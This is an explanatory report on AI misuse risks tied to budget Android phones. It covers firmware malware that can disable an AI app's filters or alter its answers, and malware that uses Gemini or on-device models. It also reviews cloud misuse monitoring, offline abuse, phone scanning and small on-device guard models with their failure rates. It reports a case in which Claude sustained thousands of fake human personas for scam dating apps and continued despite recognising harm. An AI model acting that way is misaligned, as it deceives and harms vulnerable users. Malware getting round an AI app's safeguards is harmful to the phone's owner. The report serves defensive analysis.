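By February 2026, 13,715 Kaspersky users had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules, according to Securelist. Because the count includes modules, it probably covers some people who had an infected app but clean firmware. The highest numbers were in Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands. Kaspersky can only count devices that run its software, so this ranking partly reflects where it has customers.

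The number has since grown considerably. *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026) reports Kaspersky's count for the first ten months of the year. Some of the increase may come from better detection because, according to The Hacker News, Kaspersky first disclosed Keenadu only in late December 2025.

Kaspersky found the full backdoor only in tablets, but the security company Sophos has found Keenadu on phones. By early March 2026, Sophos had detected it on more than 500 devices of nearly 50 models, most of them cheap. The malware was in the launcher, the app that displays the home screen. According to Kaspersky, Keenadu in a system app like this can install other apps without the owner's knowledge, but it can't get inside every app. An AI app's filter would therefore be harder to reach on these phones than on the Alldocube tablets. Sophos's list included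 no Alldocube devices, which shows how much each company's results depend on its customers.

Keenadu resembles an older family of malware called Triada. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Built into Android Firmware* says that Kaspersky first described Triada in 2016 and that criminals got it preinstalled on some phones in 2017, as Google later confirmed. Triada is still evolving, with about twenty variants in 2026. According to Markovic, Triada or Keenadu was on 88% of the devices on which Kaspersky found preinstalled malware that year.

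BADBOX 2.0 is larger than the original BADBOX, which infected 74,000 devices, but much of it is on television boxes. HUMAN Security's *BADBOX 2.0* (2025) estimated that it had infected more than a million devices, some before sale and others through apps from unofficial stores. Four months later, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million uncertified devices. More than a third of the infected devices that HUMAN observed were in Brazil, where cheap devices with open-source Android are popular, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Krebs on Security reported that the FBI and Google were still looking for the operators in January 2026.

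A fourth case is more clearly about cheap phones. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Midnight Mimosa, ad-fraud malware that the security company Bitdefender found in the firmware of phones from several brands. Some were counterfeit Samsung or Apple phones. One phone Bitdefender examined cost about $180, so the problem isn't limited to the cheapest models. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) lists Doogee and Cubot among the brands. Doogee is also on Sophos's list of brands with Keenadu.

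| Malware | Reported number | Where most detections were |
|---|---|---|
| Keenadu, Kaspersky, to February 2026 | More than 13,000 devices | Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil, Netherlands |
| Keenadu, Kaspersky's count in Markovic, January to October 2026 | More than 220,000 devices | Not given |
| Keenadu, Sophos, to early March 2026 | More than 500 devices | 40 countries, with no breakdown |
| BADBOX 2.0, HUMAN Security, March 2025 | More than 1 million devices, including televisions | Brazil, United States, Mexico, Argentina |
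| BADBOX 2.0, Google, July 2025 | More than 10 million devices, including televisions | Not given |
| Midnight Mimosa, Bitdefender's count in Antoniuk, over about two years | Thousands of devices | Mexico, France, Italy |

These figures don't show what share of cheap phones have preinstalled malware, because the companies didn't test a representative sample.

### Evidence from Africa and South Asia

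None of these counts has a separate figure for Africa or South Asia. Sophos lists Lava, an Indian company, among the infected brands but doesn't say where the infected Lava phones were.

In 2020, the security company Upstream reported that Tecno W2 phones sold in several African countries came with the Triada malware preinstalled. Their maker, Transsion, blamed a supplier. This shows that firmware malware has reached a major African budget brand, but not how common it is there now.

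In the South Asian case, from 2019, the malware arrived in ordinary-looking apps rather than in firmware, then replaced other apps on the phone with copies that contained advertising code. Trend Micro's *Agent Smith Malware Infecting Android Apps, Devices for Adware* lists India, Pakistan and Bangladesh among the countries with the most infected devices. The malware exploited a flaw that let it alter an app without invalidating the app's signature. Google had fixed the flaw in late 2017, so missing security patches probably helped the malware spread. The same method could have removed a filter from an AI app, although few phone apps had language models then.

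### Can the owner remove it?

Deleting malware from the firmware is usually impossible. The system's storage is read-only, and an Alldocube tablet would no longer start without the infected library. A factory reset doesn't help because it erases the owner's data but not the system.

The best solution is clean firmware from the maker. Alldocube has released new versions, and Kaspersky has confirmed that those it checked don't contain Keenadu. If the maker hasn't released a clean version, Securelist suggests that owners try to install clean firmware themselves, but warns that this can leave the device unusable. Markovic reports that some of this malware survives even a reinstallation. Kaspersky recommends not using an infected device until it has clean firmware, but that is hard for someone with only one phone.

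Malware in a single system app is easier to deal with. If the launcher is infected, for example, the owner can disable it and install another. A developer who discovers that some users have infected phones can warn them or block the AI app on those models, but updating the app can't repair Android.

Google has updated its scanner, Play Protect, to block apps associated with BADBOX, but the devices in that network were uncertified and lacked Google's protections. Preinstalled malware can also interfere with Google's software. For example, Midnight Mimosa disables the Play Store while it installs some of its apps, perhaps to avoid detection.

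Even the Android version in a phone's settings can be false. ThaiCERT's *Cheap Android Phones from China Found Preloaded with Trojanized WhatsApp and Telegram* (2025) describes phones that reported Android 14 but ran a modified version of Android 12. A developer who restricts an AI app to recent versions of Android could therefore be relying on false information.

Suppose a charity is buying several hundred cheap phones for an offline health assistant. Kaspersky recommends testing samples before placing a large order, but warns that a dishonest supplier could send uninfected ones. Keenadu stayed inactive for about two and a half months before it downloaded any modules, so a two-week trial that only looked for strange behaviour would probably have missed it. The charity should also scan the firmware, and repeat the scan after updates.

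### Has malware used an AI model on the phone?

In the confirmed case of malware using an AI model on a phone, the model recognises images rather than writing text. In January 2026, Doctor Web's *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps* described malware that opens websites in a hidden browser and clicks on their adverts. It downloads a machine-learning model to the phone, takes screenshots of the hidden pages and uses the model to find the parts to click. *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection* (Paganini, 2026) explains that this helps with adverts that change too often for a fixed script.

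Keenadu's operators included the same program among their modules, so firmware malware has already delivered a local AI model to phones. Soon after Doctor Web published its report, Keenadu's server began deleting the module from infected devices. The model only looked for adverts and had no refusals to remove.

The other case, PromptSpy, uses a language model in the cloud. The security company ESET described this Android malware in February 2026. It sends Google's Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with instructions on where to tap, which help the malware keep itself running on different makes of phone. PromptSpy uses generative AI only for this. Its main purpose is to let somebody else control the phone remotely. ESET hadn't seen it on any customer's device, so it may have been only a proof of concept. However, a website that apparently distributed it suggests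 that the developers had targets in Argentina.

Gemini's refusal training probably won't reliably stop this kind of misuse, because a request for help tapping through a phone's menus looks harmless. Google can at least block the account behind the requests, which it couldn't do if the malware ran a downloaded model on the phone. But a downloaded model would be awkward for malware to use, because it needs a large download and more memory than many cheap phones have free, so the owner might notice the slowdown. There seems to be no public case of Android malware that does this.

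### The attacker and the owner are different threats

Malware lets an outsider act against the phone's owner, who may want every safeguard to work, whereas in model misuse the owner tries to get around the safeguards. The table compares the two threats, assuming the malware can get inside every app, as Keenadu's full backdoor can.

| Safeguard | Outsider using malware in the system | Owner misusing a model |
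|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The malware could change the question, the answer or the model file | The owner can reword the request or, with a downloaded model, try another build |
| Built-in instructions, word filters and guard models on the phone | The malware could disable them while the app runs | The owner can install a modified app or choose one without them |
| Android's sandbox and permissions | The malware can bypass them | They don't limit what the owner asks the model |
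| Security patches and malware scanners | They stop many attacks, but often can't remove malware from firmware | They don't change the model's answers |
| Checks and logs on a server, for cloud apps | They still work, but may blame the owner for the malware's requests | They still work |

An attacker would usually have little reason to make somebody else's chatbot answer harmful questions, and would profit more from changing its answers to harmless ones. On the cheap phones that ThaiCERT describes, altered copies of WhatsApp and Telegram replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own, so that victims sent them money. Malware could similarly change the phone number an AI assistant gives for the user's bank. Better refusal training wouldn't prevent this, because the malware would alter a good answer after the model had given it.

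If the model runs in the cloud, malware could also send it requests through the owner's account. The provider's server could still refuse them, but closing the account would punish the victim. Infected phones can also relay other people's internet traffic, which could help a banned user return under a different IP address.

Clean firmware and timely security patches protect a phone's owner from attackers, but they don't stop the owner from using a downloaded model to write scam messages. Training the model to refuse more reliably might discourage that owner, but it wouldn't keep malware off the phone. Both threats can occur together when someone installs a modified app to avoid a model's refusals and gets malware with it.

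## Would anyone notice misuse of a model running offline?

Other people would usually notice misuse of an offline model only if it led to a complaint, a suspicious payment or police obtaining the phone. A cloud provider can notice misuse while it is happening, but with an offline model nobody except the user sees the requests. Child-protection bodies and police have good evidence that offenders use locally run models to make sexual abuse images, mostly on computers. There seems to be no public case of anyone caught misusing a language model running on a phone, but such misuse would be very hard to detect.

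### How providers find misuse in the cloud

Cloud providers use classifiers, programs that flag potentially harmful requests and answers. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it also summarises large numbers of conversations automatically to look for patterns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists tips from partners and public information as other starting points for investigations. Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts, and ban the accounts.

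A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why it helps to see many conversations at once. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as invented people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of these people and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for video calls so that suspicious users would see a human face.

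No single conversation revealed the scheme. The built-in instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but continued. Anthropic doesn't say which clue came first. The table lists the main clues in its account and what would have happened to them if the model had run on the users' phones.

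| Clue | What it showed | With an offline model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and the model's reasoning | Invented people talking to real users, some of them in distress | The provider never sees them |
| Built-in instructions | An order never to admit to being automated | The provider never sees them, but an expert could find them in the app |
| Number of messages | The size of the operation | Lost |
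| Accounts that shared a network of relays | Links between apparently separate customers | Lost |
| The developers' documents | Features that hid the payment system from app-store reviewers | Visible only if the developers still use a cloud model for their programming |
| Apps, websites and payments | The business itself | Still visible |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second case, in which a network in Cambodia used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to pose as police. The first lead came from WhatsApp, which could still have supplied it if the scammers had used an offline model. But OpenAI would then have had no accounts to ban, and it would not have seen the conversations about workers' debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggested that some of the people sending the messages were themselves victims of trafficking.

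Cloud monitoring has large gaps too. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and the platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use several companies' models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of it. Running a model offline therefore removes a useful but unreliable form of detection.

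### What can still be seen?

| Clue | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics that people agree to share | How often an app runs, on which phones, and whether it crashes | The requests themselves, and everyone who declines to share |
| Sign-ins | Who opened an account and when they connected | What they did offline, and copies they gave to others |
| Model downloads | How often people fetched a particular file | Who used it and for what |
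| Seized phones | Possibly the model and whole conversations | Anyone the police don't already suspect |
| Messages, images and payments | The harm, and sometimes who caused it | Usually which model helped, and on what device |

Usage statistics and sign-ins are the weakest clues to misuse, because someone planning it can decline to share statistics and choose an app that doesn't require signing in. Both are still useful for finding ordinary faults. If thousands of users of a health app report bad answers after an update, the developer can act without reading anyone else's conversations.

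Download counts show interest in a model but not how people use it. Lin and colleagues found 25 models without proper safeguards that had each been downloaded more than a million times. One person or automated system can download a file repeatedly, and copies passed on by memory card aren't counted.

Seized devices can provide much better evidence. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, entered ten test prompts into each of three programs for running local models on Windows and Linux, shut the computers down, and searched the disks. One program had kept every prompt and answer. Another had kept every prompt typed into it, but no answers. The third, in one mode, had left no prompts on the disk. The model files also record the type of model and how heavily it is compressed, which can help an expert judge whether that model could have written a particular text.

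Murtuza didn't test phones. A phone app that shows the user a list of past chats has to store them, so police who can unlock the phone may well find them. But police first need a reason to seize the phone, and they have to think to look for a model.

The results of misuse are the only clue that doesn't depend on which software the offender uses. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a Danish-led investigation of a man who sold subscriptions to AI-generated abuse images. Police arrested him in 2024, then identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests in 2025. They could do this because he had customers, but someone who makes such images and never shares them leaves no such trail.

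Fraudsters have to reach a victim and collect money, which gives phone companies, messaging services and banks a chance to notice the fraud. But Europol reports that criminals are increasingly using devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to send texts directly to nearby phones, bypassing the phone company's network and its usual checks.

### Who misuses models that run locally?

The strongest evidence concerns images made on computers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, tracks offenders' discussions on hidden forums. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" because the models run locally and have no effective moderation. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud models, because the providers might identify them. Offenders also share small add-on files that adapt an image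 model to produce abuse material, and ordinary laptops and desktops are powerful enough to make these files. Europol also says such images often come from offline models.

The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. AI-generated pictures were still only about 1% of abuse images in 2025 (4,586 of 449,298), according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

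These figures don't measure how much material exists. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. That alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise, especially as much better open video models appeared in 2025. But the IWF can't see files that stay on an offender's own device or move through encrypted private channels, so the true amount is probably much higher than its count. The totals also don't separate images made offline from those made with cloud services.

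There is less evidence for text, and most of it concerns servers and computers. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web-based applications that used models without proper safeguards, along with 229 open-source projects and 32 listings on criminal forums. The uses included sexual role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Europol says fraudsters often use publicly available language models whose safeguards they have bypassed, but doesn't say whether these run in the cloud or on the criminals' own machines.

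Anthropic's investigators also found local models in three government or military projects. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and uses a model on the service's own computers to write reports on people. A Russian team was developing attack drones with a small language model on board to control their behaviour. In China, a military researcher connected software for choosing targets to a model on an internal network. Anthropic discovered all three projects because the developers also used Claude. It would have had no way of finding them if the developers had used only local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the surveillance platform continued to work.

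On phones, the confirmed case is still the advertising malware that uses a downloaded image-recognition model to decide where to click. ThaiCERT's *Android Malware Uses AI to Generate Ad Clicks, Spreads via Xiaomi GetApps* (2026) adds that the apps were harmless when first published and received the malicious code in later updates. Doctor Web (2026) lists the malware's spread among the main trends of the first quarter. This misuse is unusually visible because the malware has to fetch a model from a server and click on adverts, while someone who asks an offline chatbot to write a threatening letter does neither.

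### Does the lack of phone cases mean there is little misuse?

Low use probably explains some of the lack of reported misuse. Most of the cheapest phones can't run a useful language model, and someone with a laptop can run a better one. A fraudster can also get good results from a free cloud service by asking for harmless-looking text, such as a friendly message from a bank, so they have little reason to use a slow model that heats up their phone.

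However, we would see very few cases even if misuse were common. A scam message doesn't show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Police can usually prove fraud from the messages and payments, so they don't need to find out. Images are a little easier to trace because the file sometimes includes the names of the software and model that produced it.

Suppose 1,000 people use offline phone models to write scam messages, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in a public report that identifies the model. We would expect 0.1 reported cases, with a 90% chance of seeing none. If the chance were one in 100, we would expect ten cases, and seeing none would be strong evidence that far fewer than 1,000 people were doing this. These numbers are invented, but the true chance for text is probably closer to one in 10,000 than to one in 100.

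For sexual images, offenders' own discussions suggest they use computers, so it is reasonable to guess that few use phones. For text, we can infer almost nothing from the absence of cases. Police could cheaply get better evidence by recording whether the phones they already seize in fraud cases contain a language model. This would show whether fraudsters have started using these models, though it wouldn't measure misuse by people who are never caught.

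### What could a phone-sized model add?

Comparisons between open and closed models usually use the best open models, which are far too large for a phone. The IWF cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trail commercial cloud systems by several months. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters, and storing them at 4.5 bits each would take more than 560 GB. A phone with 6 GB of memory can run a model about one five-hundredth of that size.

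In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the most capable models of six to twelve months earlier. Models for budget phones must be much smaller than those that fit on such a card, which has about 32 GB of memory, so they probably trail by well over a year, and by more on difficult tasks. Model size made a large difference even in Song and colleagues' test of school arithmetic.

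The gap may narrow as developers train small models on the answers of large ones. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and trained its Qwen models on it, including Qwen 3.5. Anthropic doesn't say whether the phone-sized versions were trained this way. According to Anthropic, a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even from conversations that hardly mention dangerous subjects, and it doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards.

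Many harms, though, such as short scam messages, don't require a model near the frontier. The dating-app studio used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and reserved Claude for long conversations without human help. This suggests that a small model is good enough when a person picks from its suggestions, but less reliable when it has to keep a false identity consistent for days.

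Slow answers wouldn't prevent large operations either. The Samsung phone in Okenla and colleagues' trial took a median of 14.3 seconds per answer. At that rate, 28 phones running day and night could produce the dating apps' 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Heat and long conversations would slow them down, so a real operation would need more phones. Criminals already run equipment on this scale. Europol describes a Latvian group whose customers created more than 49 million online accounts using its 1,200 devices, which held 40,000 SIM cards.

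Language makes more difference. A fraudster in Kano who speaks Hausa can write a convincing message without help, but a foreign gang needs a model that writes Hausa well, and the gang can't check whether it does. Small models write Hausa poorly, and even the 7-billion-parameter model that Lemofouet and colleagues tested did badly in the language. Indonesian is probably easier because models have far more text to learn from. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompts and an automated chatbot. A good phone-sized model could probably write many of the short messages such a scheme needs, but a cloud model would make fewer mistakes.

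Sexual images made without consent don't require a frontier model either, because a recognisable face can be enough to humiliate someone. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that make fake nude pictures. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared them. The technology was already good enough to cause serious harm in 2023. That year, the chipmaker Qualcomm also showed an image model with about a billion parameters running on a flagship Android phone. A language model such as Gemma can't make these pictures, so this kind of offline misuse depends on how well the phone runs an image model. A cheap phone may run one too slowly or not at all. There seem to be no figures on how often people use phones to make such images offline.

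A phone-sized model adds much less to work that requires expert knowledge. Anthropic investigated a researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which mainly gave clerical help with data and planning. Both are far more capable than anything that fits on a budget phone. A phone-sized model would probably also add much less to complex hacking operations, in which several AI agents search networks, write code and respond to defences over many hours.

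The most realistic danger from offline models on phones is therefore an increase in existing kinds of fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. Each case may do much less harm than a biological attack, but there could be many of them, and the victims may live where banks and police offer little help.

### Who benefits when nobody can watch?

The lack of monitoring also protects people from governments and companies. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian security organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, and Chinese police units that tracked protesters and religious minorities. The Malian platform flags people who use encryption or virtual private networks, and can write a report on any phone number without requiring a court order. A journalist in Bamako who asks a cloud chatbot about a politician reveals to the network at least that she has contacted the service, whereas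 an offline model can answer her without sending anything from her phone.

Users can't always trust the company behind a chatbot with what they type either. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while customers believed Moonshot's own model was answering. DeepSeek did something similar. Requests that Chinese AI companies passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. An offline model would have kept all of this on the users' devices.

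Offline use is safer than the cloud for these people, but it doesn't fully protect them. If police seize the journalist's phone, they may recover the same kind of chat history that Murtuza found on computers, and malware could read her questions as she types them. An app for people at risk should let them turn off chat storage. This would also deprive investigators of evidence against criminals, because the developer can't limit the setting to people at risk.

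### The dispute over scanning on the phone

One proposal for restoring some visibility into misuse is to have the phone scan for illegal material and report it. This goes further than an on-device filter that blurs or blocks an image without telling anyone.

The case for scanning is strongest for known images of child abuse. The IWF cites a 2017 Canadian survey in which nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen their images, and 30% said this had happened. Companies that run encrypted messaging apps cannot see the pictures sent through them, and Europol says offenders choose these apps for that reason. A check before encryption could stop a known image from spreading while leaving the rest of the conversation unread. The IWF supports checks at upload and argues that companies can design them to protect privacy.

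Apple planned a system of this kind in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage with a list of known abuse images, using perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay the same when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. Apple could have examined the matches only once an account had about 30, and its staff would have checked them before reporting the user. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

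Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of the matching program from Apple's software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that this was not the final version and that further checks would catch such cases. Critics' more basic objection was that a phone that can search for one list of pictures can also search for others, so a government could demand that Apple add protest posters or banned religious texts. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. Critics replied that a company can't always refuse to obey the law in a country where it sells phones. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

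European governments have since had a similar argument. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to look for abuse material, including in encrypted messages. To comply, an encrypted service would probably have had to scan messages on the phone. After long disagreement, the governments agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. It would make permanent a temporary rule that lets companies scan voluntarily. Supporters of compulsory scanning object that services could choose not to scan at all, while privacy campaigners worry that companies will be pressured into scanning.

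Apple's method would do little about offline AI, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list. The phone would need a classifier that guesses whether an unfamiliar image is illegal, and false alarms would be a much bigger problem. Suppose people take a billion photos, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal photos and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would find 900 real cases and raise about a million false alarms. More than 99.9% of its reports would concern innocent people, and strangers would review some families' bath-time photos.

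Text would be even harder to scan, because novelists, fraud investigators and worried parents have good reasons to discuss crimes with a chatbot. The dating-app case also shows that a harmful scheme can consist of conversations that each look harmless, and a scanner on one phone couldn't compare them with thousands of others as Anthropic did. If the scanner sent the conversations to a server for comparison, the model would no longer be private in any useful sense.

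There is therefore a serious case for scanning for known abuse images when they are shared, although governments might still extend the list of images. The case for scanning what people ask an offline model is much weaker, because it would subject ordinary users and dissidents to constant inspection, while a determined offender could use a computer or a phone without the scanner.

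## Which controls could still work on these phones?

Some controls still work on cheap phones, but each protects against only some harms, and many are easy to remove. A small filter can check requests offline, but anyone who modifies the app can remove it. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo, but it won't stop the model from writing scam messages. Phone companies and banks can block some fraud whatever software the sender used, though they can do little about harassment or fake nude pictures.

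An ideal control would fit on a phone with 4 to 6 GB of memory, work offline, keep working in a modified app, and rarely get in the way of honest users.

### Guard models small enough for a phone

In September 2024, Meta released a compressed guard model for phones. It labels a request, or a request together with the answer, as safe or unsafe. In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe how they reduced it from the standard version's 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed four of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, and simulated 4-bit rounding during training. They also cut the number of tokens it can produce from about 128,000 to 20, because a guard only has to write a verdict and the number of a harm category.

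On a Motorola Razr, the guard began to output its verdict within 2.5 seconds. Checking both the request and the answer would therefore add at most about 5 seconds. The wait could be much longer on a budget phone. A Redmi 9A would probably take more than a minute to check 200 tokens, based on its speed with a model about half the guard's size.

The table compares the compressed guard with the standard one on Meta's internal test. F1 combines the share of harmful content a guard catches with the share of flagged content that is harmful, and 100 is a perfect score. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content the guard flags.

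| Language | F1, compressed | F1, standard | False alarms, compressed | False alarms, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.4 | 89.9 | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Hindi | 78.2 | 81.5 | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Indonesian | 83.3 | 87.5 | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Vietnamese | 82.5 | 81.9 | 13.0% | 9.9% |

The compressed guard does slightly better in English, but it raises more false alarms in six of the eight other languages tested. Bengali, Swahili and Hausa weren't tested. If 10 of every 1,000 Indonesian requests were harmful, a guard with a false-alarm rate of 12.1% would block about 120 of the 990 harmless ones. Ordinary questions are probably easier to judge than those in a safety test, so the real number may be lower, but anything close to 120 would be too many for a health assistant.

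*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller filter, with 15 million parameters, which would take up about 60 MB even at 32 bits each. It reads only the user's request and decides whether the chat model should answer. The check took about 135 milliseconds on average on three phones, the oldest a Galaxy S21. The Redmi 9A generated text about 30 times as slowly as a Galaxy S23, and a similar slowdown would bring the check to about 4 seconds.

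The filter reduced unsafe answers from seven small models by at least 87% on average. Its reported filtering accuracy of 94% doesn't show how often it blocks harmless requests, because all 170 test requests were harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The filter also got 97.75% right on the team's own data, which includes harmless requests. Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they used ChatGPT to write all 2,440 of those requests. Real users word their questions differently, so the filter may make more mistakes in practice.

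### What the 2026 guards add

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is slow on a phone. At 10 tokens per second, 100 tokens of reasoning take 10 seconds. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one trained to reason before its verdict and one trained to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42. Na's own guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and gives only a verdict. It scored 82.90, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

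LeanGuard would take up about 0.4 GB at 8 bits per weight, which a phone with 6 GB could probably spare. When Na allowed each guard very few false alarms, LeanGuard caught far more harmful content than the reasoning guard. This comparison matters most for honest users. But LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Na provides a version for on-device use, but the speed comparison counts calculations rather than seconds on a phone. The smallest guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) needs only 8 milliseconds and 1 GB of memory, but on a data-centre graphics chip.

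*MOMAT* compares each request with 162,084 stored examples of harmful and harmless text. In tests on two compressed models with 7 billion parameters, it stopped every attack without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The search took about 150 milliseconds per request on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, but the stored examples alone would take up about 660 MB. The paper's headline result, a search more than four million times faster, comes from simulating a specialised chip that today's phones don't have.

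Phone agents, which tap through apps on the user's behalf, need a different kind of guard, because a harmless-looking tap can send money to the wrong person. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trained a guard to check each action before the agent carries it out. The guard keeps a short record of what the user authorised and what the agent has done, so it can still recognise a wrong recipient many steps later.

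The 4-bit local guard with 2 billion parameters caught 71.4% of violations and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks. A cloud model caught 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%, but every screen had to be sent to it. On a flagship chip, the local guard took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, so a task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer. It also used almost 4 GB of memory. A version with 1.6 billion parameters needed about 1.2 GB, but it caught fewer than 60% of violations before compression.

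In a separate test on 110 tasks, the larger guard reduced the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to 3. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because the guard explained what was wrong and the agent could then return to the user's request. A good guard can make an agent more useful as well as safer, but this one is for expensive phones.

### Can a small guard work in Swahili or Hausa?

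In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built guards with 279 and 560 million parameters that cover 100 languages. They grouped languages that a multilingual model represents in similar ways, trained the guards on 13 widely used languages from these groups, and relied on the similarities to cover the rest. The training languages include Hindi and Swahili but not Hausa.

Both guards would fit on many phones, but neither was much good at telling harmful requests in Hausa from harmless ones on similar subjects. On a test with equal numbers of each, the smaller guard had an F1 of 66.4 in Hausa and the larger one 71.5, while a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. Their average F1 scores across all the tests were higher, at 83.7 in English and 79.1 in Hausa for the smaller guard and 86.3 and 83.9 for the larger one. But several of those tests contain only harmful requests, so a guard that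 flags too much can still score well on them.

The non-English versions of these tests are also machine translations. On a human-written test of culturally specific harms, the smaller guard scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8.

Larger guards have trouble with African languages too. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards in ten African languages, including Swahili and Hausa. The test rules and conversations were generated from questions by 155 local experts, such as health workers and lawyers. Seven of the eight guards did worse when the rules and conversations were in an African language than in English. The best guard in English fell from 97.3 to 78.3. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 50.2 to 37.6, but its low English score suggests that its fixed harm categories didn't match the local rules.

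The smallest guard in that study has 7 billion parameters, so it is too big for a cheap phone. Running the same test on the CREST guards and on a compressed Llama Guard would show whether any guard that fits on these phones is usable in Hausa. Until then, a developer of a Hausa health assistant would do better to limit the assistant to a list of approved subjects than to rely on a general guard.

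### Android's warnings about nude images

The operating system can also check images, and already does on some of the cheapest phones. Google (2024) announced an optional feature for its Messages app that blurs pictures that may contain nudity and warns users before they send or forward one. The feature works on Android 9 or later, including Android Go phones with 2 GB of memory, and Google now says it can detect nudity in videos too. Adults have to turn it on, but it is on by default for supervised children and signed-in teenagers, according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*.

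The image check runs in a system service called SafetyCore. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* explains that the service examines content only when an app requests it, and that it doesn't send the content or the result to Google. This avoids most of the privacy problems of scanning that reports users. But the developer of an image generator can leave the request out, and anyone modifying an app that includes it can remove it.

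The warning still works when a fake nude picture arrives in Google Messages, whichever software made it, so it protects a child who receives one unwillingly. It does less for the person in the picture, because classmates who want to see it can tap through the warning or use another messaging app. The classifier also can't tell whether that person has consented. Google doesn't seem to publish the feature's error rates, but a mistake does little harm when an adult can choose to view the picture anyway.

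### Can developers build safeguards that are hard to remove?

A model can't easily reveal information that was left out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from a training dataset, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

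The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about the removed subjects, and their other abilities showed no decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects, more than ten times as much as existing methods for protecting a finished model could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so filtering is less useful if the phone can search the web.

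Knowledge filtered out of the training data should stay missing after compression, because rounding weights can't add facts the model never learned. Still, nobody seems to have tested filtering on 4-bit builds or on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The bigger problem is that filtering doesn't address the most likely misuse of these phones. Writing a message that pretends to be from a bank takes no rare knowledge, and a developer can't remove every example of persuasion or family emergencies from the training data without ruining the model.

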